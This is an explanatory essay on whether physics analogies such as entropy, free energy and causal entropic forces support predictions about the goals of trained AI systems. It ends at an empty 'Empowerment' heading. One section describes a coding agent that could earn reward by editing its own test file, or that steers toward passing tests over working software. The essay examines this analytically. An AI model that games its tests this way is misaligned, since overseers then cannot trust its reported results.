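# How much weight analogies from physics deserve in arguments about AI goals

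## The ideas from physics and the goals of trained AI systems

Some predictions about the goals of AI systems rest on ideas from statistical mechanics, which explains heat, pressure and the behavior of gases through the motion of very many particles. People who make these predictions typically point out that a gas released in one corner of a room soon fills it, because far more arrangements of its molecules are spread out than bunched up. They argue that, similarly, far more possible goals are alien to human purposes than friendly to them, so we should expect alien goals from a powerful AI system about as confidently as we expect the gas to spread.

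In *The Second Law of Intelligence*, Fadli (2025) gives this idea a mathematical form. He defines an "ethical entropy" over a list of goals that a system might pursue, and argues that noise in training makes it grow unless developers keep doing corrective work. The numerical support comes from running his own equation with figures for a seven-billion-parameter model, not from measuring a real model's goals. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal compare an AI system that matches its developers' specification to a warm pot in a cold room. Both are in a rather special configuration, which random changes might be expected to spoil. They test this hypothesis against what language models do and conclude that it is probably false for current ones, but leave it open for more powerful systems.

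Judging such arguments requires a little knowledge of both physics and machine learning. The two fields share many terms that do not always mean the same thing in each.

### Entropy, counted with coins

Four tossed coins can land in 16 arrangements. Physicists call a full arrangement, such as heads, tails, tails, heads, a microstate, and a coarse description, such as "two heads", a macrostate. Only one arrangement gives four heads, while four give three heads and six give two.

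The entropy of a macrostate is the logarithm of the number W of its microstates:

S = k ln W

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the count into physical units. With k set to 1, four heads has entropy 0, three heads has 1.39 and two heads has 1.79. The logarithm is convenient because it makes entropies add when counts multiply, as they do for two sets of four coins, which have 16 × 16 = 256 joint arrangements.

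ComPADRE's *The 2nd Law of Thermodynamics*, a teaching page by the physicists Ben Geller and Joe Redish, uses coin tosses to explain why smoke never gathers in a corner of a room. Four coins split evenly in only six of the sixteen possible outcomes. With 100 coins, more than 96% of tosses give between 40 and 60 heads, and with as many coins as a room has molecules, large departures from an even split are too rare to matter in practice. Smoke could gather in a corner, but far too few of the possible arrangements of its particles would put it there.

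The count assumes that all 16 arrangements are equally likely. If the coins are bent so that each lands heads 90% of the time, four heads comes up in 66% of tosses and two heads in 5%, though the number of arrangements has not changed. The rule that sets how much weight each possibility gets is called the measure. *Information Security and Quantum Mechanics* lists equal weighting as a postulate that Boltzmann added to the entropy formula, so it does not follow from the logarithm.

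For unequal probabilities the formula becomes S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures only how widely probability is spread. The 16 arrangements of four fair coins have an entropy of 2.77, and the bent coins have 1.30. Fadli's ethical entropy is a quantity of this kind, so it equals zero for any system certain to pursue a single goal, whether that goal is the intended one or a terrible one.

### Temperature, the Boltzmann distribution and free energy

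Temperature connects entropy to energy. Physicists define it by

1/T = ∂S/∂E

so the inverse of temperature is the entropy that a body gains per unit of added energy. A cold body gains a lot from one more unit and a hot body gains little. When the two touch, a unit of energy that passes from hot to cold adds more entropy on the cold side than it removes on the hot side. That is how *Coconuts and Islanders* (2019), a guide to the subject, gets from the definition to the familiar fact that heat flows from hot things to cold ones, and it is why the pot cools.

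A small system that exchanges energy with large surroundings at temperature T settles into the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy:

pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/kT) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If two states differ in energy by one unit, and k is again set to 1, the higher-energy state is 37% as likely as the lower at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, it is about 1/22,000 as likely.

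Free energy puts energy and entropy on a single scale:

F = E − TS

Suppose each of four coins adds one unit of energy if it lands tails. Four heads then has the lowest energy, but an even split has the most arrangements. The macrostate with the lowest free energy is the most probable, and which one that is depends on the temperature.

| Tails | Arrangements | Entropy | F at T = 0.5 | F at T = 1 | F at T = 10 |
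|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.31 | **−0.39** | −12.86 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.21 | **−15.92** |
| 3 | 4 | 1.39 | 2.31 | 1.61 | −10.86 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At low temperature, the system is most likely to be in its lowest-energy arrangement, even though that is only one of 16. At high temperature, it is more likely to be in one of the others because there are more of them. The same tradeoff applies to whole distributions. *Relative Entropy and Statistics* (2008) explains that the Boltzmann distribution minimizes average energy minus temperature times entropy, so a higher temperature gives entropy more weight relative to energy.

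The formula can also be used in reverse, which matters for arguments borrowed from physics. Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, point out that anyone can take a list of probabilities, pick a temperature, and solve for the "energies" that would have produced it. The coin that lands heads 90% of the time then has an energy gap of ln 9, about 2.2 units, between tails and heads. This gap restates the 90% probability and doesn't correspond to any physical energy in the coin. Baez and Pollard call energy and temperature metaphorical in such uses, but find the metaphor useful because it comes with theorems.

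### Equilibrium and the second law

A system is in equilibrium when the overall distribution over its states no longer changes (dp/dt = 0) and there is no net flow between the states, even though its parts keep moving. When evenly spaced cars circle a ring road, the number on each stretch stays constant, but there is a net flow of traffic around the road. Physicists call this a steady state and reserve the word equilibrium for cases without circulation.

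Baez and Pollard consider any process that moves among finitely many states, where the rate of each move is constant and depends only on the present state. They prove that free energy never rises in such a process if it is calculated with energies derived from a steady state. The process is certain to end up in a given steady state only if it has no other.

The second law of thermodynamics is narrower than its reputation suggests. As *The Statistical Interpretation of Entropy* (Timberlake, 2010) puts it, the law covers large systems that exchange nothing with their surroundings, and their entropy may rise or stay the same but does not fall. If a system is not isolated, its entropy can fall as long as entropy rises by at least as much elsewhere, which is how a refrigerator works. For small systems, the law is only a tendency. Geller and Redish estimate typical fluctuations at about one part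 in ten million for 10¹⁴ molecules, but 10% for a hundred molecules.

The law rests on a claim about probability, and the probability comes from a measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) describes a framework in which physicists represent every possible condition of a gas as a point in a huge space, group together the points that look alike from outside, and define the entropy of each group by its size under a chosen measure. A gas that starts in a small group will probably turn up in the largest one, the equilibrium group, but only if it wanders through the space. The entry notes that counting alone would assign an equilibrium even to a system in which nothing ever moved. In a solid, the molecules vibrate around fixed places in a lattice and reach only a small part of the space that the count covers. Philosophers of physics still disagree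 about whether the enormous size of the equilibrium group nearly suffices to explain why a gas spreads or whether the explanation needs further assumptions about how the molecules move.

Gas molecules follow the laws of motion, and none of them is trying to spread out. "The gas seeks higher entropy" is shorthand for the fact that most of the molecules' possible trajectories lead to higher-entropy states.

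### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. These numbers determine how the model turns the text so far into probabilities for the next piece of text. Nobody writes the weights by hand. They get their values in two of the several development stages that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes.

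The first is pretraining. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. For text, the usual task is to predict what comes next, and a loss function scores each prediction. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. A prediction made with probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one made with probability 0.01 costs 4.6. After each batch of examples, an algorithm called gradient descent works out which small change in each weight would lower the loss, and makes it:

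θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss on the batch and η for the size of the step. Each batch is a random sample, so the steps are noisy, and this noise is what people usually have in mind when they speak of the "temperature" of training. Pretraining leaves developers with a base model, which can continue almost any text.

Post-training then shapes how the base model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning the network trains further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, with the same kind of update. In reinforcement learning it produces its own outputs and a reward function gives each one a number. The number may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check, for instance whether a program runs correctly or a mathematical answer is right. A basic form of the update is

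θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ ln π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives output y to prompt x, r is the reward and b is a typical reward for comparison. Outputs that score above b become more likely and the rest become less likely. The reward acts here as a multiplier on a change of weights. The model need not see it at any point.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, while earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

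### Reward, optimal policy, trained policy and goal

Suppose a company trains a coding agent by rewarding it whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests. If someone asks what this agent "is optimizing for", the question could be about at least four things.

The **reward** is the number that the tests produce. It is part of the training setup, like the loss in pretraining, and it exists whether or not anything in the agent represents it.

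An **optimal policy** is a rule for choosing actions that would collect the most reward on average of all possible rules, though several may tie. If the agent can edit the test file, the optimal policy may well be to edit it. An optimal policy is a mathematical object, so one can prove theorems about it without training anything.

The **trained policy** is what the weights compute after a finite number of updates from a particular starting point. It can fall far short of the optimum. If the agent never tries to edit the test file during training, no update reinforces doing so, however much reward it would have earned. How far short trained policies fall in practice is unsettled. *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks which reinforcement learning algorithms optimize reward in finite time or, failing that, why the limit of infinite training should be a fair approximation to real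 training.

The agent's **goal** is what its behavior steers toward across different situations, including ones that training did not contain. One version of the coding agent might steer toward working software and another toward passing tests. As long as the tests are sound and the agent can't tamper with them, both versions write the same programs and earn the same reward. On a task with a broken test, they behave differently. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. The agent may also fit neither description and instead have a set of habits that don't amount to a single goal.

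Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is the best-known attempt to distinguish a system's reward from its goal. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led it to pick up trash, and these need not include any interest in reward. One contributor to the discussion of *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that Turner's thesis fails even for the simple update rule above, because of meta-learning, in which the outer training process produces a network that itself runs a learning algorithm. The two sides disagree about what training tends to produce, but neither treats reward and goal as the same thing by definition.

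### The families of argument

Arguments that borrow from physics differ in which of these four things they are about, and in which piece of physics they use.

- One family equates intelligence with keeping future options open, and models an intelligent system as one that maximizes causal path entropy, the entropy of the paths it might follow from its present state over a fixed period.
- The free energy principle, which began in neuroscience, treats things that persist as minimizing variational free energy, an upper bound on how surprising their observations are under a model.
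- A group of theorems concerns optimal policies, and gives conditions under which most reward functions favor states from which an agent could obtain a great deal.
- Counting arguments, the gas comparison among them, infer the probable goals of a trained system from the share of possible minds that have such goals.
- Another line of work describes training as settling into a minimum of free energy, with the loss in the place of energy and the volume of well-fitting weights in the place of entropy.
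- For fine-tuning with a penalty on drifting away from the starting model, a short calculation gives the optimal policy the form of a Boltzmann distribution, with reward in the place of negative energy.
- Equilibrium arguments look at agents already at work, alone or in competition, and ask whether their behavior settles down and in some cases whether it obeys detailed balance, the condition that each transition is as frequent as its reverse.

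## When an argument borrowed from physics supports its conclusion

All of these arguments transfer something from a physical system to an AI system, sometimes a theorem and sometimes little more than a picture. Philosophers of science have long tried to say when such a transfer supports the conclusion, and physics and economics both offer well-studied cases for testing their answers.

### How philosophers judge analogies

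An argument by analogy uses a familiar system, the source, to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form: the two systems are alike in some known respects, and the source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too.

Physicists around 1800 compared heat to a fluid because it flows from hot places to cold ones. The total quantity of a fluid doesn't change as it flows, so they concluded that the total quantity of heat doesn't either, and they thought of heat as a substance called caloric. The philosopher Mary Hesse, using terms from John Maynard Keynes, would call the known similarities between heat and a fluid the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source (fluids) that nobody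 has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target (heat). Conservation of heat was part of the neutral analogy until the mid-nineteenth century, when James Joule and others showed that heat and work can turn into each other.

Judging an analogy by counting similarities gives absurd results. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", applied to line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to infer that line segments of the same length do. An extra similarity can also weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica, but cold works against life, so ancient Mars is the better candidate.

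Hesse therefore set stricter conditions. The source and target must share observable properties, a causal relation in the source must connect the shared features to the inferred one, and the target must not be known to lack any essential property of the source. The heat–fluid analogy fails the last condition, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. The demand for observable similarity is harder to defend. Ohm's law for current in a wire (Δv = iR) has the same form as Poiseuille's law for fluid in a pipe (Δp = V̇k), and physicists have often made progress from shared equations alone. Most of the physics applied to AI is of this formal kind, so Hesse's first condition would rule it out whatever its details.

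Paul Bartha starts with the source instead. He requires a clear connection within the source between the shared features and the inferred one, which he calls the prior association, and a reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. One of his examples comes from geometry. Among rectangles with a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a fixed surface area. The result holds for rectangles because two adjacent sides have a fixed sum, and a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. In a box, the areas of the three faces that meet at a corner also have a fixed sum, and their product is the square of the volume, so the same reasoning shows that the cube has the largest volume. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but none of the differences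 affects this proof.

Bartha's conditions are meant to show that a conjecture deserves investigation, which is less than showing that it is probable.

John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), doubts that any general scheme can sort good analogies from bad ones. In his view, a particular fact about the two systems justifies the inference, and people have to investigate whether that fact is true. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that there were mountains there. His inference was justified because the patterns were shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. The moon's resemblance to the Earth hardly mattered, since a comparison with a head turning in lantern light would have worked as well.

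In Norton's other cases, scientists test analogies by measurement. According to the Reynolds analogy, which engineers use, hot gas in a pipe loses momentum and heat to the walls by the same mechanism. Its exact form is f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St heat transfer. Measurements have shown that this equation holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow. In the 1930s physicists modeled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid held together by surface tension. The model implies that a nucleus becomes unstable when Z²/A reaches about 42, where Z is the number of protons and A the number of protons and neutrons together. Uranium-238, at about 36, is close to the limit, and the model accounts well for fission. However, it puts the energy levels of excited nuclei too far apart. The same analogy can therefore be reliable for one prediction and unreliable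 for another.

According to the Stanford entry, Norton's approach gives little guidance when nobody knows what the shared fact is, or when the analogy is supposed to establish that fact. Norton replies to critics that whether a setting is hospitable to a given inference is itself a factual matter. Many of the relevant measurements don't exist yet for AI, so Bartha's two conditions are a practical way to decide which facts to look for.

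### Carnot's water wheel

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat*, tried to find the most work any engine could get from heat. He accepted the caloric theory, so he believed that as much heat left an engine as entered it. He reasoned that the work had to come from heat falling from a hot body to a cold one, much as a water wheel gets work from falling water.

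Norton (2022) reconstructs Carnot's proof in *How analogy helped create the new science of thermodynamics*. Suppose a reversible engine does 100 units of work while moving some caloric from a boiler to a condenser. Run backwards, it uses 100 units of work to return the same caloric to the boiler. Now suppose a better engine gets 110 units of work from the same fall of caloric and drives the reversible engine backwards. All the caloric returns to the boiler, and 10 units of work are left over that came from nothing. Carnot rejected this as perpetual motion. He concluded that no engine can get more work than a reversible one from the same caloric between the same two temperatures, and that it makes no difference whether the engine runs on steam, alcohol or mercury. The same proof works for water wheels, with water in place of caloric and height in place of temperature.

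Carnot's conclusion is correct, but his proof needs repair because an engine turns some of its heat into work. A reversible engine running between a boiler at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300 kelvin does 100 units of work for every 300 units of heat it draws, and discharges the other 200. A better engine might do 110 units of work from the same heat and discharge 190. If it drove the reversible engine backwards, the boiler would get all its heat back, the condenser would lose 10 units of heat, and 10 units of work would appear. Energy would be conserved, so Carnot's objection that something had come from nothing would no longer apply. William Thomson and Rudolf Clausius supplied the missing premise, the second law of thermodynamics, one version of which forbids a process whose only effect is to turn heat from a single body into work. With that premise, the best possible efficiency is 1 −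 T(cold)/T(hot), here one third, which depends only on the two temperatures, as Carnot had found.

According to Norton, a false picture of heat led to a true result because heat and water share the properties the proof needs. In both cases, the work comes from a difference in level, and the process can run very nearly in reverse. The proof doesn't depend on water being wet or heavy. Norton calls the caloric theory a fortuitous error because it made the cold body an obvious part of every engine. Someone who started from the modern idea of energy might have looked for an engine that turns all its heat into work.

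Entropy also passes through a reversible engine undiminished, as caloric was supposed to. Bagnoli (2016) concludes that it corresponds to the falling water in a waterfall. In the example above, the entropy entering is 300/450 and the entropy leaving is 200/300, both two thirds. Multiplying two thirds by the temperature drop of 150 gives the work done, 100, just as multiplying the weight of water by its drop in height gives the work available from a waterfall.

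Carnot presented the waterfall analogy only after his proof, and he was careful about how far to take it. A waterfall's power is proportional to its height, but he wrote that nobody yet knew whether caloric falling from 100 to 50 degrees would give more or less work than the same caloric falling from 50 to 0. He left the question for later investigation.

One success like this is weak evidence that borrowing from physics generally works, because people remember the borrowings that succeeded. Comparing heat to a fluid also misled physicists into believing that heat was conserved, and comparing light to sound and water waves misled them into believing that an ether carried light.

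### Utility and energy

In economics, utility is a number that represents how much a person values a collection of goods. In *More Heat Than Light* (1989), a history of exchanges between physics and economics, Philip Mirowski argues that the founders of neoclassical economics, which explains prices through individual choices, modeled utility on energy. According to emptywheel's *Deconstructing Neoclassical Utility* (2015), a blog post on this argument, his main examples are Jevons, Walras, Pareto and Edgeworth, who all had training in mathematics and physics and were explicit about the parallel.

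The mathematics does look similar. Many forces in mechanics are the slope of a potential energy, and in the economic model prices are proportional to the slope of utility:

p ∝ ∇U

This holds because a buyer who has spent money as well as possible gets the same extra utility from the last dollar spent on each good. But mechanics also has a conservation law, under which kinetic energy plus potential energy stays constant when there is no friction. Mirowski argues that the economists adopted the mathematics without dealing with this law. If spending plays the part of kinetic energy and utility the part of potential energy, their sum should stay constant.

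An economist who expected spending plus utility to be conserved, like a total in physics, would be looking for a quantity that a buyer's behavior doesn't define. Suppose a buyer has 12 dollars to spend on two goods, priced at 1 and 2 dollars, and the utility of x units of one and y of the other is xy. The best purchase is 6 units of the cheaper good and 3 of the more expensive one, which gives a utility of 18. If the more expensive good drops to 1 dollar, the best purchase is 6 of each and utility rises to 36, so spending plus utility goes from 30 to 48. If we square every utility, the buyer makes the same purchases but the two sums become 336 and 1,308, so the purchases don't determine the total.

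Economists can fairly reply that their theory needs the maximization but not the conservation law. As Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* explains, Samuelson's method of revealed preference reads people's preferences off their choices, so utility need not be a substance. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson recalls being struck by the mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson's remark that the shrinking of a gas under pressure is really a mathematical theorem about surfaces of a certain shape. The same mathematics applies to a firm that maximizes profit. But Samuelson had no patience with economists who looked for an economic counterpart of entropy or energy.

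On an economics mailing list, raghu (2008) agrees that utility theory has many faults but denies that its origin in an old idea of energy is one of them. That seems right. Mirowski's criticism is a good objection to treating utility as a substance that persists through trade, but a much weaker one to modeling people as maximizers, which depends on whether their choices are consistent enough for the model to fit.

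### Five tests

These cases suggest five tests to apply to each family of arguments about AI.

1. Are the quantities defined in the new domain? Spending plus utility is not, because its value changes when we relabel utilities without changing anything the buyer does. If someone assigns a temperature to a training process or an energy to a goal, there should be a way to measure it that doesn't presuppose the conclusion. The "energies" that Baez and Pollard derive from a list of probabilities would fail this test, since they only restate the data.

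2. Do the law's assumptions hold there? The ones that matter are those the proof uses. Carnot's belief in caloric was false, but his result survived because a true premise could take over its role. If an argument about AI relies on the second law, its author has to say what corresponds to an isolated system, or why the argument works without one.

3. Does the conclusion depend on a measure or parameter chosen by hand? Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter, and we know nothing else about them. If we give equal weight to equal ranges of side length, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimeters. If we give equal weight to equal ranges of volume, only one in eight does. Neither answer tells us anything about the factory until someone finds out how it chooses sizes.

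4. Does the argument rule anything out? One engine with an efficiency of 40% between 450 and 300 kelvin would refute Carnot's result. The claim that people maximize utility rules out nothing if their utilities may change with every purchase. If their preferences stay fixed, it does exclude some behavior, such as strictly preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea.

5. Has anyone checked it on trained systems? A simulation of the argument's own equations doesn't count, because it can only show what those equations imply. The experience with the liquid drop also suggests checking each prediction separately, as a success with one may not extend to the next.

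### Three grades

An argument that does well on the first three tests yields a derived result, meaning a conclusion that follows by proof from assumptions that hold for the systems in question. It then no longer matters that the mathematics came from physics. A derived result can still be narrow. Carnot's theorem, for example, sets the maximum efficiency of a heat engine, but an engineer can't learn from it how close a real engine comes to that maximum.

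A testable hypothesis is definite enough to be wrong, but nobody has yet shown that its assumptions hold. The Reynolds analogy was at this stage before engineers measured where it worked. A hypothesis's connection with physics may be a good reason to run the experiment, but the weight it deserves afterward should depend mostly on the result.

An illustration helps people understand an idea but predicts nothing on its own. The waterfall, as Carnot used it, is a very good illustration. It is a mistake to treat an illustration as additional evidence for the idea it illustrates.

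Many arguments combine steps of different grades. For example, a paper might prove that optimal policies have some property, then assume that trained policies resemble optimal ones. The claim about optimal policies is a derived result, but the conclusion about trained policies is a testable hypothesis because it also depends on the assumption.

### Weight in numbers

Bayes' theorem gives a way to say how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing E if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing E if H is false. To update, multiply the odds of H by this ratio:

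new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that a certain kind of training produces a certain goal. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If an experimental result has a 60% chance of occurring when the hypothesis is true and a 40% chance when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 1.5, and observing it raises the odds to 0.375, a probability of about 27%. A result with a 50% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false has a ratio of 10 and raises the probability to about 71%.

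| Starting probability | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 91% |

If people could offer an analogy equally well whether or not its conclusion were true, its likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing it should not change the conclusion's probability. Almost any system with many possible states can be compared to a gas, so the fact that the comparison can be made is almost no evidence about what the system will do. Finding that the assumptions behind the gas law hold for the system would support the conclusion, because they are more likely to hold if the conclusion is true.

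One complication, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an analogy usually rearranges facts people already knew, and Bayes' theorem gives no update for old information. One response is that a good analogy shows that a new hypothesis deserves a starting probability high enough to be worth testing. On that view, the 20% may already include the analogy, and counting the analogy again as evidence would be a mistake.

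An experiment on the source system provides new information, but its relevance to the target can be hard to judge. Theory predicts that black holes emit Hawking radiation, and physicists have built laboratory systems whose equations match those of black hole models. Dardashti and colleagues argue that if such a system shows a counterpart of Hawking radiation, this is evidence that real black holes emit it. Crowther and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether the modeling framework describes real black holes. Experiments on toy models of training raise the same question, but researchers can also examine the full-sized network.

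Several analogies for the same conclusion may also support it less than they seem to. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 3.4 and raise a 20% probability to 46%. If all three restate a single observation, such as that a system has a great many possible states, the combined ratio is at most 1.5 and the probability rises to at most 27%.

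## Intelligence as entropy maximization

Some researchers have proposed that intelligence is a form of entropy maximization. If that were true, we could learn something from physics about the goals of any intelligent system, including an AI, however it was trained. In the best-known proposal, *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) describe a force that pushes a system toward states with more possible futures, and they report that it makes simple simulated objects use tools and cooperate.

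### From entropy to a force

Entropic forces are a standard part of physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back mostly because its long molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Picture such a molecule as a chain of ten links lying along a line, each pointing left or right. Only one arrangement puts the free end ten steps to the right of the fixed end, but 252 arrangements put the two ends in the same place, so random jostling tends to shorten a stretched chain. The pull is

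F = T ∇S

where T is the temperature and ∇S is the slope of the entropy, which points toward macrostates with more arrangements.

Wissner-Gross and Freer keep this formula but change what it counts. A microstate is now a whole path that the system might follow over the next τ seconds. All the paths that start from the same present state make up one macrostate, and its causal path entropy is

S_c = −k Σ Pr(path | start) ln Pr(path | start)

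The sum runs over all paths, and becomes an integral when the motion is continuous. The causal entropic force is then

F = T_c ∇S_c

A walker moves along a corridor of five cells. At each step it moves one cell left or right with equal probability, except that from an end cell it can only move inward. Over two steps, a walker who starts in an end cell has two equally likely paths, which gives an entropy of 0.69 (with k set to 1). A walker who starts in the middle cell has four equally likely paths, which gives 1.39. Starting in either of the other two cells gives 1.04. A causal entropic force would therefore push the walker toward the middle.

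The force has two free parameters. The causal path temperature T_c sets its strength, and the horizon τ sets how far ahead the paths run. The horizon can change the direction of the force as well as its size. If we look only one step ahead in the corridor, the three inner cells each offer two paths, so nothing pushes the walker from one to another. T_c is not the temperature of anything in the system. The simulations include a heat bath with its own temperature T_r, and the strength of the force depends on the ratio T_c/T_r.

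Wissner-Gross and Freer list three cases in which the force vanishes: the dynamics are the same at every position, the time horizon is zero, or the system and its surroundings are deterministic. In the deterministic case, the force vanishes because each starting point has exactly one future.

### The four simulations

In the simplest simulation, the force pushed a particle in a two-dimensional box toward the center, the point farthest from the walls. In the next, it made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and keep it balanced. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that an upright pole can fall in any direction with little effort, so it has more possible paths than a hanging one.

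The other two simulations imitate tests that psychologists give to animals. In the tool-use puzzle, the force acted on a large disc. One small disc lay near it, and another sat inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. The large disc knocked the loose small disc into the tube, which freed the one inside. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments could each reach one handle of a string, and pulling both handles together would move an object within their reach. A separate force acted on each disc. The discs lined up and pulled the handles at the same time, which brought the object in.

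These behaviors appeared only when the energy kT_c was larger than the typical energy of the system's own motion, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. The horizon also had to be longer than the system's typical timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a half circle under gravity. Someone who wants interesting behavior therefore has to choose both parameters to suit the system. For the cooperation puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer also picked the masses and the drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone.

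"Causal Entropic Forces" concludes that such forces might be the basis of a general, potentially universal, model of adaptive behavior. It suggests that a real agent could estimate the force by sampling imagined futures from a learned model of its world. The theory doesn't cover how the agent would learn that model, though such learning is a large part of what people usually mean by intelligence.

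### Kappen's objection

The physicist Hilbert Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that the force in these examples should be zero. His argument applies to any system in which the next state depends only on the present state plus random noise. The entropy of a path is then a sum of the entropies of its steps:

S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + Σ E[sₜ(xₜ) | x₀]

Here x₀ is the starting state, sₜ(xₜ) is the entropy of the single step taken from state xₜ, and E is an average over the states that the system might have reached by then. If the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, then in one dimension each step has entropy

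s = ½ ln(2πe v)

where v is the variance of the noise. This depends on how wide the bell curve is but not on where its center lies. Forces inside the system, such as gravity on the pole, move the center and leave the width alone. So if the noise has the same variance everywhere, every starting state has the same path entropy. The slope of a constant is zero, and there is no force.

The corridor shows the same thing. Suppose a walker that would bump into a wall stays put for that step. Every cell has two equally likely outcomes per step and four equally likely paths over two steps, so the path entropy is 1.39 throughout and no force acts on the walker. The earlier version had a force only because a walker at the wall had just one possible move, which made its path less random there.

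One of the two exceptions Kappen allows is walls that absorb whatever hits them. Some paths then disappear, and the entropy can depend on the starting point. In a corridor where a walker disappears on hitting a wall, the surviving two-step paths contribute 0.69 to the entropy for a start in an end cell and 1.39 for a start in the middle. But Wissner-Gross and Freer state that collisions in their examples are elastic, and Kappen argues that a bounce only produces the mirror image of the path that would have continued through the wall. However, Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation gives zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region, so the boundaries may help explain the simulated behavior.

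The other exception arises when the entropy covers only some of the system's variables and the rest are hidden. The future of the visible part then no longer depends only on its present state, so the sum above fails. Kappen thinks this might explain the tool-use and cooperation results, though not those for the particle or the pole. The original paper doesn't mention hidden variables as a requirement.

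Another problem is that the path entropy diverges as the time steps become infinitely short. The usual remedy is to measure it relative to some reference motion. This relative entropy can depend on the starting state and might produce the reported force, but the result depends on the reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify.

They do not appear to have published a reply. Later researchers have often used a different definition, which avoids the problem. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which models group decisions, gives every available future path the same probability. The entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, so places with more paths have higher entropy. The equal weights are an assumption here, much as Boltzmann's equal weighting of arrangements was, and the physics of the system does not require them.

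In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), the physicist Matthew Turner derives flocking from a related rule. Each simulated bird has five possible moves and looks six steps ahead, which gives 15,625 imagined paths. It assumes the other birds will fly straight on, works out what it would see along each path, and chooses the move that leads to the greatest variety of views. The birds often form dense, aligned flocks, although no rule makes them stay together or fly in the same direction. The flocks block roughly half of each bird's field of view, as observed in some real flocks. Here the entropy comes from a tree of possible choices, so Kappen's argument doesn't apply. Turner's rule is a testable hypothesis about animals, not a claim that a physical force pushes them.

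### Does anything obey such a force?

Marcus and Davis (2013), in the *New Yorker*, call the proposal's physics make-believe. Over time, a gas particle is equally likely to be anywhere in its box, and it doesn't head for the center. No physical law lets an unaided cart balance a pole. In the simulations, the particle moves to the center and the cart balances the pole because the programmers added the force.

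The science writer Philip Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, partly defends the paper. Physicists have long asked what would happen if a system followed a rule that real systems may not, and he thinks the results are interesting as that kind of exercise. He is much less impressed by a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, which presented the idea as a powerful new kind of artificial intelligence that could earn money trading stocks. Ball saw little evidence for this and no explanation of how the software worked.

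This defense justifies the paper as exploratory physics but leaves it without a basis for a prediction about AI. If causal entropic forces were a law of nature, they would act on an AI system however its developers had trained it. But if they are a rule that a programmer can choose to add, they describe only the systems to which somebody has added it, or in which training has produced something equivalent. People would have to check case by case whether training had done so.

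Marcus and Davis also object that keeping options open is a poor account of what intelligent creatures do. Apes prefer grapes to cucumbers, and when offered both they take the grapes instead of waiting to keep the choice open. People marry, deliberately closing off options. A defender can reply that a well-fed ape has more options than a hungry one, and that marriage opens some futures while closing others. But if grapes and cucumbers leave the ape equally able to act afterward, the theory predicts no preference between them. And if the defender may decide what counts as an option after the fact, the theory is compatible with any behavior.

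A resemblance to intelligent behavior is also not strong evidence that the same mechanism produced both behaviors. Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, simulates walkers that cannot look ahead. They move to random empty neighboring squares on a grid and stop when they touch at least two others. They still form long chains, which connect one side of the grid to the other once about 46% of the squares are occupied. If the walkers were placed at random and never moved, this would take about 59%.

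### Empowerment

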